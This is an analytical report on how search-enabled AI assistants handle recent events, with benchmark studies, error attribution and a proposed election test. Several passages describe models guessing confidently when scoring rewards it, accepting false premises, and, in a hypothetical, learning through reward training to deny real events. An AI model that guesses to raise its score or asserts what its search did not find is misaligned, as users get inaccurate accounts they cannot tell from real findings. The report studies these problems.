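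How much an empty search proves depends on how likely the search was to find an announcement if there was one. Let p be the probability, before searching, that an announcement exists, and d the probability that the search would find it. If the search never turns up a false announcement, Bayes' rule gives the probability that one exists even though the search found nothing:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

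The table applies this to three searches, again with invented numbers. One column starts from even odds and the other from 86 per cent, the chance that someone has declared since the 60-day-old page in the example above was published.

| Search that found nothing | Chance of finding an existing announcement (d) | Chance that one exists, starting from 50% | Chance that one exists, starting from 86% |
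|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, national race | 98% | 2% | 11% |
| Web search, local race | 30% | 41% | 82% |
| Current official list, local race | 99% | 1% | 6% |

An empty search is strong evidence that nobody has announced a candidacy for a national race, because dozens of outlets would report it. It barely changes the odds for a county race, which the index may not cover at all. An assistant that writes "no candidates have been named" in both cases treats strong and weak evidence as the same.

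Searching again helps only if the new search could find something the earlier one missed. If each search had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a report of an event that had happened, nine failures in a row would lower the probability that it had happened from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. But nine queries to an index that lacks the page will all fail for the same reason. Opening the election office's list is more useful than rewording the query any number of times, provided the list is current and the question is who has formally filed.

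An assistant can't observe d directly, but it can get a rough idea of it from the other search results. If a search returns several reports on the race from the past week and none mentions a candidate, the index probably covers the race well. If the newest result is two years old, the search provides very little information about the present.

### Rejecting false premises and accepting surprising news

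An assistant has to correct a user who asks about the death of a politician who is still alive, but accept the premise and give the news when a user asks about a real death that morning. If the model finished training months earlier, both premises may seem equally unlikely based on its training data.

Suzgun and colleagues tested whether four models with web search could reject false premises. They took questions based on four days of BBC reports from the US and Canada and changed one detail in each, such as who had done something or when. Each model answered 100 altered questions. Accuracy fell from 88–96 per cent on the original questions to 19–70 per cent on the altered ones.

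| Model | Correct answers to altered questions | Flagged or corrected the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time. After the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson died, one question stated that his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., had died at 84 and asked for the son's birth name. GPT-5 gave the son's full name without mentioning that he was alive.

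The fall in accuracy partly reflects the format of the test. In the researchers' published examples, the right choice was an added sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer". Claude flagged 78 false premises but chose the right option only 46 times, so in at least 32 cases it flagged a false premise and still picked a wrong answer. In an ordinary chat, the user would probably have seen the correction. The share of false premises that a model flagged is a better guide to what users would experience, and GPT-5 still did badly on that measure. Suzgun and colleagues describe the results as suggestive, not as a measure of everyday behaviour.

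The test also can't show whether a model is too sceptical, because every altered premise was false. A model that rejected every premise would have had a perfect detection rate. The original questions had true premises, but models had no option to deny them.

Suppose a company trains a model to do better on such tests by rewarding it for correcting strange claims about recent events, all of them false. The model could learn to check claims against sources, or to distrust any claim that doesn't match its memory. Both habits would earn full reward in training, but the second would make the model deny surprising events that really happened.

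A hypothetical example shows how a test could miss the damage. A model is asked 1,000 questions about surprising events, 800 with true premises and 200 with false ones. Before training, it rejects 36 per cent of the false premises, as GPT-5 did, and 1 per cent of the true ones, so it accepts 128 falsehoods and denies 8 real events. After training, it rejects 80 per cent of the false premises, as Gemini 3 Pro did, but also 10 per cent of the true ones, so it accepts 40 falsehoods and denies 80 real events. Total errors fall from 136 to 120, and a test with only false premises would show a large improvement, even though false denials have risen tenfold.

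Search can ease this conflict by letting the model check whether a premise is true. When Suzgun and colleagues asked Grok 4 about the actor James Van Der Beek on the day he died, Grok searched to check the premise that he had died, found a report confirming it and answered correctly. This check works less well in the first minutes after an event.

Several studies come close to measuring false denials. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models' fact-checking performance dropped sharply on claims from after their cutoffs, but an overall drop doesn't show how often they called true claims false. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) asked models loaded questions about German parties' positions before the 2024 European election. The researchers collected answers to questions with true and false presuppositions, but analysed only the answers to those with false ones and left the comparison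 to a follow-up.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) has a more suitable design because it includes both true and false claims about events on which the model had no reliable knowledge. The researchers kept eight such events out of 20, including the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. The final set had 240 false claims and 40 true ones. The model had classified 122 of the false claims as ones it could refute from general knowledge, such as the fact that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips, and another 108 as ones it had no reliable basis for judging.

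Those 108 are the hard cases because a model can't tell them from real news without looking them up. The study's title suggests that a model's judgement can improve without making it reject true claims. But the study included only 40 true claims, so each verdict on one changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. It also concerns briefing a model rather than training it.

None of these three studies measures whether training against false premises makes false denials more common. A simple check would be to add the sixth option to Suzgun and colleagues' original questions as well, and count how often a model chooses it before and after such training.

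### Guessing and abstaining

An assistant that finds nothing can also say that it doesn't know. Current models differ greatly in how readily they do this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures it with a set of 3,000 questions called AA-Omniscience v1.1. The models answer without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, so they can't search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula for what the company calls the hallucination rate:

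incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it failed to answer correctly. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model and effort setting | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
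|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 4% |

A model with a high rate can still answer more questions correctly than one with a low rate. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of all the questions correctly, so its 11 per cent rate means that it answered about 5 per cent incorrectly. Claude Opus 5.5 had a 50 per cent rate and a net score (correct answers minus incorrect ones) of 48, which implies that it answered about 65 per cent correctly and 17 per cent incorrectly. Its share of incorrect answers was nearly four times Gemini's.

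The rate isn't falling steadily either. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that it had fallen from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, it rose by nine percentage points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

How researchers score answers can encourage guessing. If only correct answers count, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one, a guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining only when p is above one half.

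When Suzgun and colleagues tested models without answer options, by contrast, their graders marked replies such as "I could not find..." as incorrect. This makes sense for measuring whether users get the information they asked for, but it gives an honest report of a failed search the same score as a false denial. A company that tuned its assistant to such a score would have no reason to prefer the honest reply.

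A model that rarely hallucinates when tested without search may still treat an empty page of search results as evidence that nothing has happened. The type of question also matters. *LLMLagBench* found that models declined to answer between 13 per cent (Gemma 3 4B) and 99 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions about events after their training data ends. Yet Gemini, running on 2.5 Flash, named Francis as the current pope in the EBU's audit, probably because that question mentions no unfamiliar event.

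### Wording the answer

"I found no announcement" is a safer answer than "no candidates have been named", because it describes only the search. Adding the date of the evidence makes it more useful. An assistant that reads pages from July and writes "as of 9 September, no candidates have been named" presents old information as current. It could instead write "the newest page I found is from 14 July and lists no candidates", which lets the reader judge how much may have changed.

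The answer can also include any available information about the schedule. In the Swiss case, a good answer would have been, "Nominations closed on 4 September, so the candidates are probably public, but I could not find the list."

Including a date does little good if the rest of the answer is overconfident. Perplexity's denial of Maduro's capture described him as president "as of late 2025", but it also said, falsely and with no date, that the United States had not captured him. CJR is therefore too generous in calling the answer technically accurate because of the date. Its larger concern is that the answer attributed the user's question to misinformation, which CJR argues may persuade people that someone has manipulated them. That worry is reasonable, but it is the Tow Center's opinion, not the result of an experiment with users. An experiment could show some voters "none have been named"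 and others "I found none", then count how many in each group check the official list.

Companies shape this wording through their system prompts. In a version that Suzgun and colleagues read in April 2026, Anthropic told Claude that it "often can't know either way" about events after its cutoff and should tell the user so. A November 2025 prompt for Grok included the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." A model that took this literally would have more reason to treat a gap in its memory as proof that nothing had happened. Suzgun and colleagues caution that they can't attribute differences in accuracy to the prompts, since the models also differ in training and search systems.

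Anthropic's later prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which Simon Willison quotes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), gives the model a cutoff of June 2026 and the current date. It instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would, allows it to mention this when relevant, and calls for brief caveats. Anthropic doesn't publish its web search instructions, so the prompt doesn't show what Claude should write when a search finds nothing.

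A short answer can still include a good caveat, since the date of the newest source takes only a few words. Using the same caveat in every answer is a greater risk. In the constructed example, the chance after a failed search that someone has declared ranges from 1 to 82 per cent. If every answer ends with "this may have changed", a voter can't tell the county race, where someone has probably declared, from the national race, where almost certainly nobody has. "No one appears to have declared" is a fair summary when the chance is 2 per cent, but at 82 per cent the assistant should say that there are probably candidates it could not find.

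## Which stage causes most of the errors

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure which stage causes most wrong answers and reached opposite conclusions. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 71.5 per cent of errors to retrieval, meaning that the assistant found the wrong page or no useful page. Hu and colleagues examined failures by two leading models and found a mistake after retrieval in 89 per cent of one model's failures and all of the other's. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kinds of questions they asked and in how they distinguished finding a page from using it.

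### Errors on same-day news

The six chatbots in the BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues averaged 88 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, and four scored above 90. In the one-day test without answer options, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 lost the fewest points, about 11 and 13 respectively.

Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong multiple-choice answers from the main test into eight categories. Each error went into only one:

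| Category | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| Found a page on the topic with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in the wrong format | 137 | 9.2% |
| Put its own reasoning or beliefs ahead of the evidence | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
| Misread the right page | 49 | 3.3% |
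| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The first two categories make up the 71.5 per cent. The second is called source divergence. Some of the disputed answers may not be wrong. Asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from each season's figures and chose five million. The BBC article gave about six million, so the answer counted as an error.

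Only 27 errors, equal to about 0.2 per cent of the 12,600 answers, were labelled as confused dates or outdated information. Suzgun and colleagues think this is an undercount because such mistakes were often labelled as source divergence instead. One of their examples shows how that could happen. On 17 February, GPT-5 was asked how many people the Moroccan authorities had evacuated from the city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods in late January. It answered 50,000 and cited two headlines with that number, while the BBC's Arabic service reported about 180,000. The lower figure looks like an early count that later reports replaced, although the sources may have counted different things. Suzgun and colleagues present this case as a failure of retrieval and grounding, even though a user would have received an old number.

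Even if every source-divergence error had been an outdated answer, those errors and the 27 labelled ones would together make up about 4 per cent of all answers.

All three judges agreed on the label for 54.5 per cent of the errors. They all disagreed on another 9.4 per cent, where a fixed order of priority decided the label. Even if all of these had been wrongly assigned to retrieval, it would still account for 62 per cent of the errors, so disagreement among the judges can't reverse the result by itself.

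The researchers also cite their results with search turned off. Grok 4, whose accuracy fell the most, went from 0.8 wrong answers a day to 12.2, out of 25 questions from the BBC's US and Canada service. This shows how much the models need search, but it is weak evidence about what causes the errors that remain when search is on, because a stage can be essential and still cause few of them.

The results in Hindi are better evidence. The models averaged 79 per cent there, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other five languages. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the models handled badly in every language, but they did worse in Hindi even on education stories alone. With search off, GPT-5 scored about 60 per cent in Hindi and 58 per cent in English. With search on, it scored 75 per cent in Hindi and 89 per cent in English. The Hindi questions were therefore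 no harder for GPT-5 to answer from memory or by guessing, and it did worse in Hindi only when it searched.

### Errors on fast-changing questions

Hu and colleagues used the same 144 questions here as in their controlled test, drawn from three existing test sets. Of these, 49 require several steps of reasoning, and 31 come from a set designed for models that search repeatedly. The other 64 come from SealQA, whose creators revised each question until leading models failed it. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, with 70.1 per cent of the 144 correct, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64.6 per cent. On the SealQA questions alone, GPT-5.4 scored 55 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56 per cent.

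The researchers first set aside cases in which the reference answer was wrong or the grader had made a mistake. They then tested each remaining failure in up to three steps:

1. **Check what the search returned.** If the results include the gold documents, which are pages known to contain the right answer, or other pages with the same facts, the search succeeded. If not, a language model judges the queries. Reasonable queries point to a retrieval failure and poor ones to a pre-retrieval failure.
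2. **Rerun the model with the gold documents alone.** If it still answers incorrectly, the label is "interpretation", because the model can't work out the answer even from the right pages.
3. **Restore the noise.** If the model passes the second step, it answers again with the gold documents and everything the original search returned. A wrong answer now gets the label "distraction".

The second and third steps go ahead even if the first reveals a problem with the search, so one wrong answer can have two labels, one for the search and one for what came after it.

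Post-retrieval problems appeared in 88.9 per cent of GPT-5.4's reviewed failures and 100 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Problems at earlier stages appeared in 27.8 and 23.1 per cent, respectively. Distraction was the main post-retrieval problem, though interpretation errors became more common as the questions got harder.

These percentages describe very few cases. Together with the study's significance tests, they imply 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. That would mean 16 of GPT-5.4's 18 failures had a post-retrieval label and 5 had a label for an earlier stage. Because Google's search tool doesn't show its results, the researchers had Gemini search through an OpenAI model instead. Gemini's failures in the study may therefore differ from those of the product Google sells.

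Two doctoral students checked 94 failures by hand, and their conclusions closely matched the automatic labels. But they followed written rules that used the same definitions as the software, so their agreement suggests that the rules are clear but can't show that the rules identify the real cause of each error.

### Changing the search tool

Hu and colleagues also gave two models the same 144 questions with different search tools:

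| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Anthropic's search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.4 did worse with Tavily, an outside search service, than with no search. It could answer nearly half of the questions from memory, probably because its training data runs to August 2025 and 117 of the 144 questions concern 2025 or earlier. Poor search results may have led it to replace correct answers from memory with wrong ones, as a single old document did in the poisoning tests described earlier.

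Switching only the search tool changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by as much as 34 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that search is no longer the main problem. Hu and colleagues conclude that good search and strong reasoning both matter, which fits the figures better than blaming either one. But the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the search results, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.4 to work with OpenAI's search tool, for example by teaching it when to search again. When Qwen used the same tool through another model that passed on only a list of results, it scored just 2 points higher than with Tavily.

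### Why the two studies disagree

The difficulty of the questions could produce most of the disagreement on its own. Let r be the probability that the search finds a page with the answer, and u the probability that the model answers correctly once it has that page. If the model always fails without the page, then search causes this share of the errors:

(1 − r) / (1 − ru)

The table uses invented values, with equally good search in both rows.

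| Type of question | r | u | Overall accuracy | Share of errors from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detail from one report | 93% | 98% | 91% | 79% |
| Several steps and conflicting pages | 93% | 75% | 70% | 23% |

Overall accuracy in each row is close to that of the leading models in the corresponding study. Search fails 7 per cent of the time in both rows, but its failures make up a much smaller share of all errors in the second row because the model makes so many other mistakes. Both studies could therefore be right about their own questions.

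The two studies used different kinds of questions. Suzgun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write questions about a specific detail in a BBC article, such as a figure, a place or a quotation. A model that finds the right article usually only has to copy the answer, but a different article on the same event may not contain it. The questions from Hu and colleagues often require a model to combine several facts or rule out a similar person or record.

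The age of the facts probably matters too. The BBC questions were about reports that were usually less than a day old, while only 21 of the 144 questions in the other study were about 2026. Search engines have had months to index a page about an event in 2025, and other sites have had time to repeat its contents, which makes the search easier. But more outdated and conflicting pages have also built up in that time, and these make the reasoning harder.

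The studies also classify some of the same mistakes differently. One BBC question asked about the budget per episode of the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry*. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found two sources that put it below 5 million Canadian dollars, in line with the BBC. A third gave about $3.6 million, which is roughly the same amount in US dollars. Claude answered 3.6 million Canadian dollars. Suzgun and colleagues list this among their failures of retrieval and grounding. Under the other method, the search would count as successful because its results contained the answer, and the error would be in how Claude used them.

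If all 490 source-divergence errors were of this kind, the share due to retrieval in the BBC test would fall from 71.5 to 38.8 per cent. That would understate retrieval's share, because in many of those cases the model probably never found the right detail. But the category is large enough that its definition can determine which stage appears to cause most of the errors.

A similar problem arises with pages that a model finds but never opens. In the first step of their procedure, Hu and colleagues count every address the search returned, whether or not the model opened the page. A model that overlooks a good page in the list therefore passes the retrieval test without having read the answer.

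The number of labels per error doesn't fully explain the disagreement. If Hu and colleagues had kept only the earliest label, later stages would still account for 72.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures and 76.9 per cent of Gemini's, and earlier stages would account for the rest. These shares are imprecise because the samples are small, but the disagreement remains. The 72.2 per cent figure is based on 18 cases and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 49 to 88 per cent.

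Reruns improve on a judge's opinion by testing whether changing the evidence changes the answer, but they can fail by chance. Suppose a poor search caused the original error, and the model answers such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time when it has the gold documents, with or without noise. It would still fail at least one of the two reruns in 36 per cent of cases, and the error would be wrongly labelled post-retrieval. This could inflate the 88.9 and 100 per cent figures. The 72.2 and 76.9 per cent figures are safer, because in those cases the search had already returned the evidence and the model still gave a wrong answer.

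The choice of models may have widened the gap further. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 made about 65 per cent of the errors in the BBC test, so the overall shares mostly reflect the two weakest systems. The percentages Hu and colleagues published cover only the two strongest systems in their test. As search improves, a larger share of the remaining errors should come from later stages, even if the model's reasoning doesn't change.

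### Other attempts to assign blame

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *Doctor-RAG*. They trained a model to read the full record of a failed answer and classify the earliest faulty step as one of four types: a badly formatted answer, faulty reasoning, a good query that found too little, or a search misdirected by faulty reasoning. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, a widely used test of multi-step reasoning, they describe the causes as diverse, with none dominant, although Hu and colleagues cite the work as identifying retrieval as the main bottleneck. HotpotQA uses a fixed collection of Wikipedia text, so these results can't show how often outdated pages cause errors.

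The results show that chance plays a part. Rerunning the whole process fixed between 7 and 17 per cent of failed answers, depending on the system. Repairing only the step that the trained model had identified fixed between 12 and 23 per cent. The diagnoses were therefore useful, but most of the failures remained.

A missing page also doesn't prove that the search engine failed. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) points out that the engine may have been unable to find the page, or the model may never have searched for it. The search record looks the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to give the model better guidance on what to search for, while leaving the engine and its collection unchanged. If the model then finds the page, the engine could have found it all along. If it doesn't, the cause remains unknown, because an even better query might have worked.

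Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't cleanly separate the search system from the model, since the model writes the queries and chooses the sources. A company can therefore learn only a limited amount from the largest category in the BBC test, the 581 cases in which a model found too little. Those cases could call for a bigger index, better ranking or better queries.

### Simple questions about the present

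Neither of the two main studies isolates simple status questions, such as who runs a company or holds an office. These questions need only one fact, so they should produce fewer of the multi-step reasoning errors seen in the harder test. For a prominent position, dozens of pages give the answer, so a model doesn't need to find one particular article. Two other studies come closer to testing this kind of question.

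*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports tests from August 2026 of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, such as who a company's current chief executive is. Each model could search up to twice per question, and they answered between 61 and 71 per cent correctly. Kale attributes most of the failures to poor queries and poor choices of source, and fewer to how the models used what they retrieved.

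Tests with a different search system support that diagnosis. The same models scored between 85 and 91 per cent when given results from a separate system built on Google Search. GPT-5's error rate fell by about two-thirds, from 28.6 to 9.1 per cent, without any change to the model. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, even with margins of error as large as 7 points, but the separate system may also have selected or presented the text differently.

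GPT-5.4 did much worse with outside search tools on the harder questions. This is probably because a multi-step question requires the model to direct a series of searches, and a model trained to use one company's tool may do that badly with another's. A simple question needs only one good set of results.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) examines what models do when the right page is available. It covers 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including footballers' clubs, companies' officers and drug labels. In the main controlled test, every model received the same ten search results for a given fact, always including a page with the right answer. The models could open pages or answer from the snippets, the short extracts shown in the list of results.

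Accuracy on plain questions ranged from 86 to 95 per cent, excluding cases where a model declined to answer. Across all types of prompt, 6.4 per cent of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3 per cent when it opened a page and cited it. Differences between the models may explain some of that gap, because the ones that relied most on snippets included the weakest in the test.

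A smaller experiment deals with this problem by comparing each model with itself. Walters and colleagues gave three models false claims that athletes still played for their former clubs. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page among the search results, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims, and it hadn't opened any page in those 14 cases. When the researchers put the page directly into the prompt, it accepted none. A small OpenAI model's count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The much smaller Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so access to the page doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Putting the page in the prompt also removed the other search results, some of which named the old club, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reading the page from that of avoiding conflicting snippets.

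The same thing happens with a commercial search tool. On 8 August 2026, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, received 18 results and opened none of them. It confirmed the claim and cited an outdated article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna opened no page in 53.6 per cent of its tests with OpenAI's search, yet it answered 93.5 per cent of plain questions correctly. Snippets are often enough, but they can mix old and new facts. For the sports questions, 72 per cent of the result lists included the new club in a snippet and 70 per cent included the old one.

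Luna also searched every time the researchers allowed it to, so its errors in this test didn't come from failing to search. The prompts gave the current date, which many real questions don't, and most required answers in a fixed format. In a check without search, that requirement made Luna less likely to accept false claims. Its failure rate in ordinary chats could therefore be higher.

When a question is about a prominent office or company, the assistant most likely goes wrong somewhere between writing the query and reading a current page. The controlled test showed that old pages do limited damage once the model has a current one. A developer could therefore start by making its assistant open at least one recent, relevant page before answering a status question, even if a snippet seems to answer it.

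Opening every result would help less with a county election, where the search may return no page that names the new candidates. The assistant would then only have more old pages to read.

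## How to test answers whose truth changes with time

An answer key for facts that change goes out of date, just as web pages do. A test graded with an outdated key will count up-to-date answers as wrong and give credit for the stale answers it is meant to detect.

### Expired answer keys

When Hu and colleagues reviewed failed answers to their 144 fast-changing questions, they also checked the reference answers for errors. Changes in the world accounted for 86 per cent of the errors they found in the reference answers. In 76 per cent of these errors, the correct answer had changed since the reference answer was written, and in another 10 per cent, the cited pages no longer supported the reference answer.

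Under the random-change model used earlier for web pages, if the facts in a test change once a year on average, about 39 per cent of the answer keys will have expired after six months. Weekly checks keep the share below 2 per cent. Even that is uncomfortably large when the aim is to tell a stale rate of 6 per cent from one of 3 per cent, and weekly checks are far too infrequent in the days before a filing deadline.

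Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how outdated the answer keys had become in five popular question sets released between 2017 and 2023. They selected the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers and compared these with the keys. By 19 July 2025, between 24 and 64 per cent of the keys no longer matched. One set still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. GPT-4o mini gave up-to-date answers that were marked wrong under the old keys on 17 to 24 per cent of the questions, depending on the set.

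These figures are probably too high. In a checked sample, the search system had returned the right answer about 90 per cent of the time, and most of its mistakes would have looked like outdated answer keys. The 64 per cent comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Random guesses would contradict a yes/no key only about half the time, so it is hard to believe that events changed nearly two thirds of the answers. Even so, answer keys do go out of date, and researchers still use these sets heavily.

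Hu and colleagues kept many of their answer keys usable by telling the model, for two of their three sources, to answer as of a recorded year and to read words such as "latest" as referring to that year. This makes the marking fairer, but it turns a question about the present into one about the past. A year is also not precise enough for a list of candidates that changes three times in a month.

### New questions

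One way to avoid outdated answer keys is to keep asking new questions. *RealTime QA* (2022) did this every week with questions from news quizzes. It found that GPT-3 could often update its answers from newly retrieved documents but tended to give outdated ones when the documents didn't contain enough information.

That test now has mainly historical value. The best systems of its time scored roughly 70 to 80 per cent, according to Suzgun and colleagues, whose own questions about same-day news follow a similar design. Stanford AIMS's database entry, *RealTime QA*, lists the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to separate good systems. The test may also have stopped running. The developer of *relive-qa*, a project intended to continue it, noted "ended Jan 2024?", but the question mark makes this weak evidence.

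Newer tests generate their questions automatically. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns the last 24 hours of news into about 2,000 multiple-choice questions for roughly $4. Each set has a signature recording the date, the model that wrote the questions and its settings, so others can cite the exact version. Human reviewers judged 92 per cent of a sample clear enough to use. Some of the rejected questions were unrelated to recent news, such as one asking when the boxer George Foreman was born.

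Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) plan a new set of *LiveNewsBench* questions every quarter, with 200 checked by a person. Without internet access, seven models correctly answered 10 to 21.5 per cent of the first set, compared with 55 to 74 per cent of the older FreshQA set. *LiveNewsBench* is therefore a much better test of whether an assistant can find answers it couldn't give without searching.

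It can't measure stale answers, though, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out questions whose answers might change. They are working on an extension that includes such questions. Fresh news questions in general have a similar limit, since there is seldom an older answer for a model to repeat.

### Old questions with new answers

The alternative is to keep the questions and update the answer key. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues introduced FreshQA in *FreshLLMs*. It is a set of about 600 questions, including some about fast-changing facts. In October 2024, the project promised on its FreshLLMs page to update the answers weekly or on request, and a later copy of the page at Ecosyste.ms shows a version from 6 May 2025. Researchers were still using the set in 2026.

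FreshQA has become easier. On 49 of its fast-changing questions that need several steps of reasoning, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 86 per cent with search and 69 per cent without. On all 154 fast-changing questions, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 got 47 per cent right without search. Some answers may have changed too slowly for a recent model's training data to be out of date. Any outdated answer keys would also have raised the scores without search, because they would have marked outdated answers as correct.

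People have to maintain FreshQA by hand. PAT-Questions, described in *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), automatically updates the answers to 6,172 questions about the present by running queries on Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) uses records of real-world edits to write new questions. Both methods are easy to repeat, but their answer keys are only as current as the underlying records, and a county election may have no entry.

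Finance offers better data for such tests. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attaches a short program to each question, such as one asking for a company's latest closing share price. Every day the program fetches the answer from a professional data service, and the software stores it in a dated file that nobody changes afterwards. If an answer is missing, the evaluation stops instead of using the previous day's. Six recent models using ordinary web search scored between 71 and 77 per cent.

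The dates matter because answers can change within days. Of 109 questions, 76 had a new answer at least once between 14 and 16 September 2026. The previous day's answer was wrong for 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third. Four of the first day's answers were wrong on the second day but right again on the third, so a marker needs the whole history of a fact, not just its newest value.

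The total score can also stay the same while many individual answers change. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 of 85 questions correctly on both 14 and 16 September, but 11 answers had gone from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. A wrong answer on a live test isn't necessarily outdated, either. Many errors in Wang and colleagues' test, such as using a different definition of an adjusted share price, had little to do with old information.

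*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) also computes its answers at the time of the test. It reports a more relevant failure, in which assistants use past dates to answer questions about the present.

### Hard questions and fixed evidence

Leading models scored about 55 per cent on SealQA, so they still have plenty of room to improve. SealQA's creators have probably updated it since its release in 2025, because 21 of the 64 questions Hu and colleagues used have 2026 as their reference year. But the set is deliberately hard, so it can't show how often assistants fail on ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues also left the expired answer keys in when they calculated the scores.

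Frozen document sets such as *HoH* remove the search step. Every model reads the same pages, so researchers can repeat the test exactly and attribute any difference in the models' answers to how they use those pages. But the test can't show whether an assistant would have found the pages itself, and with some of these sets, a model can score well just by picking the newest page.

Ahmed and colleagues kept the document fixed and changed the date of the question, which tests only whether a model can detect that a statement has expired. This method works only for facts with a known end date. They also keep numbered versions of their whole collection, so they can add a later reversal in a new version without changing earlier results.

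### A proposed test for an election

None of these tests follows an election through a burst of changes and records what the assistants search for and read. A test that did both could take most of its parts from them. The proposed test below uses an invented race for governor as its example.

The key would be a timeline that starts before filing opens and ends with the final ballot:

| Official publication time | Who is running |
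|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | Filing opens, nobody yet |
| 5 March, 14:10 | Adams |
| 12 March, 11:30 | Adams and Baker |
| 27 March, 16:45 | Adams, Baker and Clark |
| 6 April, 10:00 | Adams and Clark, after Baker withdraws |
| 15 April, 12:00 | Final ballot: Adams and Clark |

Researchers would save a copy of the official page each time it changes and record when the change took legal effect, which may be earlier than its publication. An answer should count as stale only from publication, since an assistant could hardly have known about the change before then. People often declare their candidacy weeks before they file, so "running" should mean that someone has filed and has not withdrawn.

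Starting the tests early matters because "nobody is running" is true until 5 March. An assistant that always gives that answer would be correct before that date and wrong afterwards. Early tests also catch the opposite error, naming candidates who haven't filed.

Every day, the researchers would ask each assistant the same questions in new conversations with its memory of past chats turned off. Three wordings would test different weaknesses:

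- "Who is running for governor?" asks for a list.
- "Has anyone filed to run for governor yet?" makes a denial easy.
- "What are Baker's main policies as a candidate for governor?" contains a premise that becomes false on 6 April.

Ten runs of each wording would give 30 answers a day. For each answer, researchers should log the time, the model version, the search queries, the results and the text of every page the assistant opened. They need the text because the live page may change later. Zhang and colleagues built their questions from archived copies of articles for the same reason. With a full log, researchers could check whether the results included a current page and rerun the model with that page alone, as Hu and colleagues did.

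### Scoring the answers

The main measures would be

stale-answer rate = answers presenting a superseded state as current ÷ all answers

false-denial rate = answers asserting that nobody is running ÷ all answers given while somebody is

Suppose that ten runs of the list question on 8 April produce these answers:

| Answer | Runs | Label | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adams and Clark are running." | 4 | Right | 1 |
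| "Adams, Baker and Clark are running." | 2 | Stale | −1 |
| "Nobody is running yet." | 1 | Stale, and a false denial | −1 |
| "On 30 March, Adams, Baker and Clark were running." | 1 | Old but correctly dated | 0.5 |
| "The candidates include Adams." | 1 | Incomplete | 0.5 |
| "I could not find a list." | 1 | No answer | 0 |

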